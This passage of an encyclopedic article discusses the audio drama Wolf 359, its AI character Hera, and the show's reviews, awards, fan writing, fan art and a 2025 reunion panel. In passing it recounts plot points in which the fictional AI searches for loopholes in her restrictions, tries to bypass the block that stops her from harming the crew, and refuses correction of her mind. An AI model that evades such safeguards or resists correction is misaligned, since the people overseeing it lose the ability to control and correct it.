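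In the finale, Eiffel starts to tell Hera that he loves her, but something interrupts him. He asks her to erase everything they have been through together, and she has to be the one to do it. His consent doesn't oblige her to agree. She could refuse, as she refused Kepler, but billions of people might then die.

Hera did not wrong Eiffel, because he consented. His consent is the main thing that separates her from Pryce, who never asked anybody. It doesn't make the loss any smaller, and without the threat to Earth it would hardly have been a good enough reason for a friend to do what he asked.

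Cutter's death depends on an act of resistance very like Hera's. He has Lovelace under an improved form of mind control that does work on her. By sheer effort she turns her gun towards him, and though she can't pull the trigger, he looks away from Minkowski for a few seconds, long enough for Minkowski to kill him with a harpoon. Lovelace's resistance is as brief and as taxing as Hera's refusal of Kepler, which suggests that this kind of resistance isn't unique to machines.

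Jacobi gets the survivors onto the SI-5's ship, the Urania, as the Hephaestus falls towards the star. Hera has survived the job that Cutter took her out of storage to do. Cutter is dead, and Pryce is no longer the woman who could force her to obey. Hera can still talk to Eiffel, the friend who knew her best, but he has forgotten the years on the station that she remembers.

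## How critics and fans received the series and Hera

By 2018, listeners had downloaded Wolf 359 more than six million times, according to a study of American and British drama podcasts by the consultant Ella Watts. Podnews' *US/UK audio drama podcast research published* describes the study as a 36-page report for the BBC. The total averages roughly 70,000 downloads for each of the eighty-odd episodes, shorts and specials, and presumably fewer listeners, since some downloads are never played. Watts also reported that before the series ended, more than 900 patrons were together paying over $3,000 per episode, or a little over three dollars each. Morgan Hines, writing for the website Discover Pods in 2018, counted the show among a handful of independent podcasts that had succeeded "without the backing of a network".

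The series was nominated for two of the better-known prizes but won neither. The Parsec Awards, which honour science fiction and fantasy podcasts, made the episode *Mayday* a finalist for best long-form audio drama in 2016. The Webby Awards, which cover the internet as a whole, nominated the series as a drama podcast in 2017.

### Reviews of the series

Critics mostly liked Wolf 359, and nearly all their reservations are about its beginning. Sarah Griffin, who reviewed it in 2018 for The Irish Times' *Podcast of the week*, thought the early episodes sometimes sounded like a table-read, the first rehearsal where actors read a script aloud together. Hilbert's accent made her recoil. She kept listening, partly because the show reminded her of the BBC's space sitcom *Red Dwarf*, and after ten episodes she was ready to finish the series. Lukowski and Doyle ranked the show fifteenth in *The 15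 best fiction podcasts* (Time Out, 2023). They call the beginnings "solid" but say that the show improves "a season or so in", once dialogue replaces the logs.

Reviewers also repeatedly compared it to *Welcome to Night Vale*, a hugely popular podcast styled as deadpan community radio from a desert town where terrible things happen. Stollhaus (2018), in *You Should Be Listening*, a review for a Georgetown University student paper, calls this comparison the curse of any mildly successful fiction podcast. It suits the first few episodes, in which one man at a microphone describes absurd events as if they were routine, but fits the later ones badly. Stollhaus points out that Wolf 359 is less about strangeness than about people who don't trust one another and can't survive alone, and he compares it instead to an episode of *The X-Files* trapped on a submarine.

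Much of the press attention came after the show ended. Book Riot's *The Best Fiction Podcasts You Need to Listen To* included it on 5 April 2020, and two days later Phoebe Lett put it in a New York Times playlist called *Fiction Podcasts to Get Lost In*. In May, Natalie Zutter chose it as one of ten long-running podcasts for Reactor, a science fiction magazine. Much of the world was in lockdown that spring, so a story about people confined with their colleagues had clear appeal. Book Riot recommends it for "our trying times" as a reminder that people can change for the better. Because these lists are meant to recommend shows, they are weak evidence of how a critic looking for faults would judge it.

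The sharpest disagreement is about the finale. Ramakrishnan, in *[Podcast Review] Wolf 359*, written for the university paper at Delft about two years after the series ended, found the ending "moving and wonderful" and shed a few tears. Myers (2022), in *Wolf 359 is lightyears ahead of its time*, a review for a student newspaper, calls the erasure of Eiffel's memories "a terrible ending and poor writing". Myers otherwise loves the show, mainly because of Hera.

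### What critics said about Hera

Reviewers' opinions of Hera depend a good deal on how much of the series they had heard. Griffin, who had heard the first ten episodes, describes her in The Irish Times as "moderately useless" and as comic relief, which is a reasonable description of her in those episodes. In the eleventh, *Am I Alone Now?*, Hera talks about her resentment and her search for loopholes. The host of Radio Drama Revival, a podcast that showcases audio fiction, also gave an early impression, introducing Hera as "one of the most sardonic artificial intelligences in audio fiction" when the podcast played the tenth episode.

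People who had finished the series take her more seriously. Stollhaus jokes that she is malfunctioning and yet "the most functional person on board", and calling her a person seems to come naturally to him. Ramakrishnan calls her a brilliantly written character through whom the show explores the human condition. Neither says much more about her. Book Riot praises the series as a story about personhood without naming her, though the writer admits to always getting crushes on artificial intelligences. Academic writers on AI voices and on gender in audio drama seem not to have discussed her.

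The fullest critical discussion of Hera is by Myers, a student journalist. Myers argues that when Hilbert unplugs Hera, he sees it as rebooting a faulty machine, while she experiences it as being murdered for as long as she is offline. Myers also points to smaller insults, such as Hilbert refusing to use her name and speaking to her only in commands, and says that Hera turns most of the resulting anger on herself.

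Myers then borrows a test of humanity from Eiffel, who says in one episode that Hera's memories and point of view make her a subject and no longer an object. By that test, she is human. Myers also concludes that Eiffel has stopped being human by the end of the finale because he has lost his memories. This doesn't follow. Eiffel may no longer be the same person, but he still has a point of view, since he wakes up wondering who he is, and he is already forming new memories.

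A second test in the review, compassion, would disqualify Hilbert and admit Hera. Relying on it would be risky for her, because she would have to keep passing it before a crew that knows she once tried to bypass the block that stops her from killing them. Hilbert's behaviour, by contrast, has never made anyone doubt that he is human.

Myers writes very well about Hera's glitches. She interprets Hera's vocal faults as anxious stutters and her system failures as panic attacks, and praises Urbina for using a machine to show what mental distress does to a body. The episode *Memoria* makes the comparison almost literal. Myers concludes from it that people need full confidence to function at their best, but this leaves out Pryce's code and the fact that Hera restarts while she is still struggling with it.

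### Swee's three awards

Hera also won prizes, or at least Michaela Swee did for playing her. The Audio Verse Awards are an online prize for audio fiction, and listeners choose the winners by public vote. They gave Swee an award for Hera three years running: in 2015 as best supporting actress in a short-form serial, in 2016 as best supporting actress in a long-form production with a small cast, and in 2017 as best actress in the ensemble of an ongoing drama. (The voters who filed her under short-form in 2015 gave the show itself two awards for long-form work.)

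Swee was the only actor from the series to win in 2015. The results came out that November, eleven months before *Memoria*, so voters singled out Hera when she was still a minor part with many jokes. In 2016 five members of the cast won in separate categories, which suggests that voters were then rewarding the whole show.

Wolf 359 won eighteen of these awards between 2015 and 2018. Because the public chooses the winners, a devoted following can win a show several categories at once. The prizes show that committed listeners thought Swee's performance as Hera was worth voting for year after year, but not that she outperformed every other actress in the field.

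### The fandom

The show had few fans at first, but according to Fanlore their number grew very quickly in autumn 2015, as season 2 was ending. Most of them gathered on Tumblr, where *Welcome to Night Vale* had already made fiction podcasts popular. Critics repeatedly compared Wolf 359 with that show, which had also helped it find an audience. Fans were posting stories on Archive of Our Own (AO3), a free archive of fanworks, by July 2015, and the archive held more than 2,000 works about the series in 2024. In *Abby's Podcast Thoughts*, on AO3, one user ranks Wolf 359 first among ten favourites, five places above *The Magnus Archives*, a far better-known horror series.

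The largest group of fan stories has no central romance. Fanlore lists Eiffel and Hera both as a popular couple and as popular friends, and the series leaves their relationship similarly undecided. Many stories begin after the finale and cover what it left out, including what happens to Hera after she leaves the station and how the crew lives with an Eiffel who doesn't remember them.

In an essay on Tumblr, the fan hephaestuscrew argues that names in Wolf 359 are about personhood and about how characters see each other. The second point suits Hera much better, because her name came from Cutter, but the people who use it are treating her as someone to talk to. Hilbert, who has gone by at least two names himself, won't use hers. Hera calls Minkowski "commander" when she teases her, but she calls Eiffel "Doug" in *Am I Alone Now?*, when nobody is listening.

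Another Tumblr user, commsroom, wrote *Reading Hera as Trans*. The episodes offer plenty of support for this reading. Hera begins with a designation others assigned her and later goes by a different name. She pictures herself in a body unlike anything she has, and being reminded of the difference hurts her. People with power over her claim to know what she is better than she does, and propose to correct her mind until it suits them. In *Memoria*, she would rather die than accept this kind of correction.

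The parallel is weaker in two places. Hera didn't choose her new name, and nobody on the station disputes that she is a "she", though several people deny that she is a person. Listeners can still recognise the experience of being told what they are by people who have never asked. The reading is persuasive as an account of why Hera matters to some of her audience, whether or not the writers intended it.

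The other essay by commsroom, *"Beyond This Power of My Nature"*, discusses how Hera sees herself and her relationship to humanity. She envies the humans their bodies in *Memoria*, yet she makes fun of those bodies whenever the crew treats her as different. Both reactions could come from being left out. In *Memoria*, she imagines being in the room with the others, and a body may matter to her mainly because it would let her join them.

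### Drawing someone who has no body

Most fan artists give Hera a human form. Fanlore describes the usual design as a short young woman with blue skin and blue or white hair, sometimes with glowing skin, blank white eyes or circuits on her body. A less common version is a short white woman with nothing to mark her as an AI. The series gives little information about what anyone looks like, so fans had to invent the human characters' looks too. They agree most closely about the characters who appeared earliest.

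An artist who draws the whole crew has to decide how to show Hera, a problem the podcast's producers never had. Following the script literally would mean leaving her out or drawing her as a speaker on the wall. That would be accurate, but it would also put her back in the situation that makes her unhappiest, hearing her friends in a room she can't enter. She daydreams about having a human body, so drawing her with one seems kinder and truer to the character.

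The details of her design are harder to defend. Blue skin and circuits make her easy to recognize, but they also remind everyone that she isn't human, and such reminders make her sad. Drawing her without them comes closer to her daydream, but it makes her look like just another member of the crew, and the jokes about biology show that she isn't ashamed of being something else. Her size is also odd. Fans usually draw Minkowski as muscular and Lovelace as tall, but they draw Hera as small and young, even though she runs the entire station and once dumped liquid nitrogen on Hilbert.

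Myers prefers not to settle on one image of Hera. While listening to *Memoria*, she sometimes pictures a frightened little girl curled up in a ball, and at other times a headstrong teenager fighting off an invasion of her privacy. She thinks the episode is more powerful because it has no visuals. A standard design gives up the freedom to picture Hera in different ways, but nobody has to use it, and a drawing doesn't affect Hera's mind. A story in which somebody builds her a body would be different. Her friends would need to ask her first, and she might well say that she had wanted the company rather than a body.

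### The reunion in 2025

New listeners still find the show by word of mouth. In *My First Impressions of Wolf 359*, the blogger orbitalmartian reports having heard fifteen episodes in 2024 after someone recommended the show on a social network. In August 2025 Kinda Evil Genius Productions used the old podcast feed to announce a live-streamed panel at the London Podcast Festival on 7 September. Kings Place's *What happened at London Podcast Festival 2025* (2025) lists the panel among the highlights of a day of audio drama. By November the feed carried introductions to new podcasts by Urbina and Sherr-Ziarko.

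The venue billed the Kinda Evil Genius Productions reunion panel as a tenth-birthday party, although the show had turned eleven the month before. Its listing includes seven guests: Urbina, Shachat, the composer Alan Rodi, and the actors who play Minkowski, Lovelace, Maxwell and Cutter. It does not include Valenti or Swee. The listing describes Hera as "over-worked and under-appreciated", and she makes much the same complaint in episode 11.
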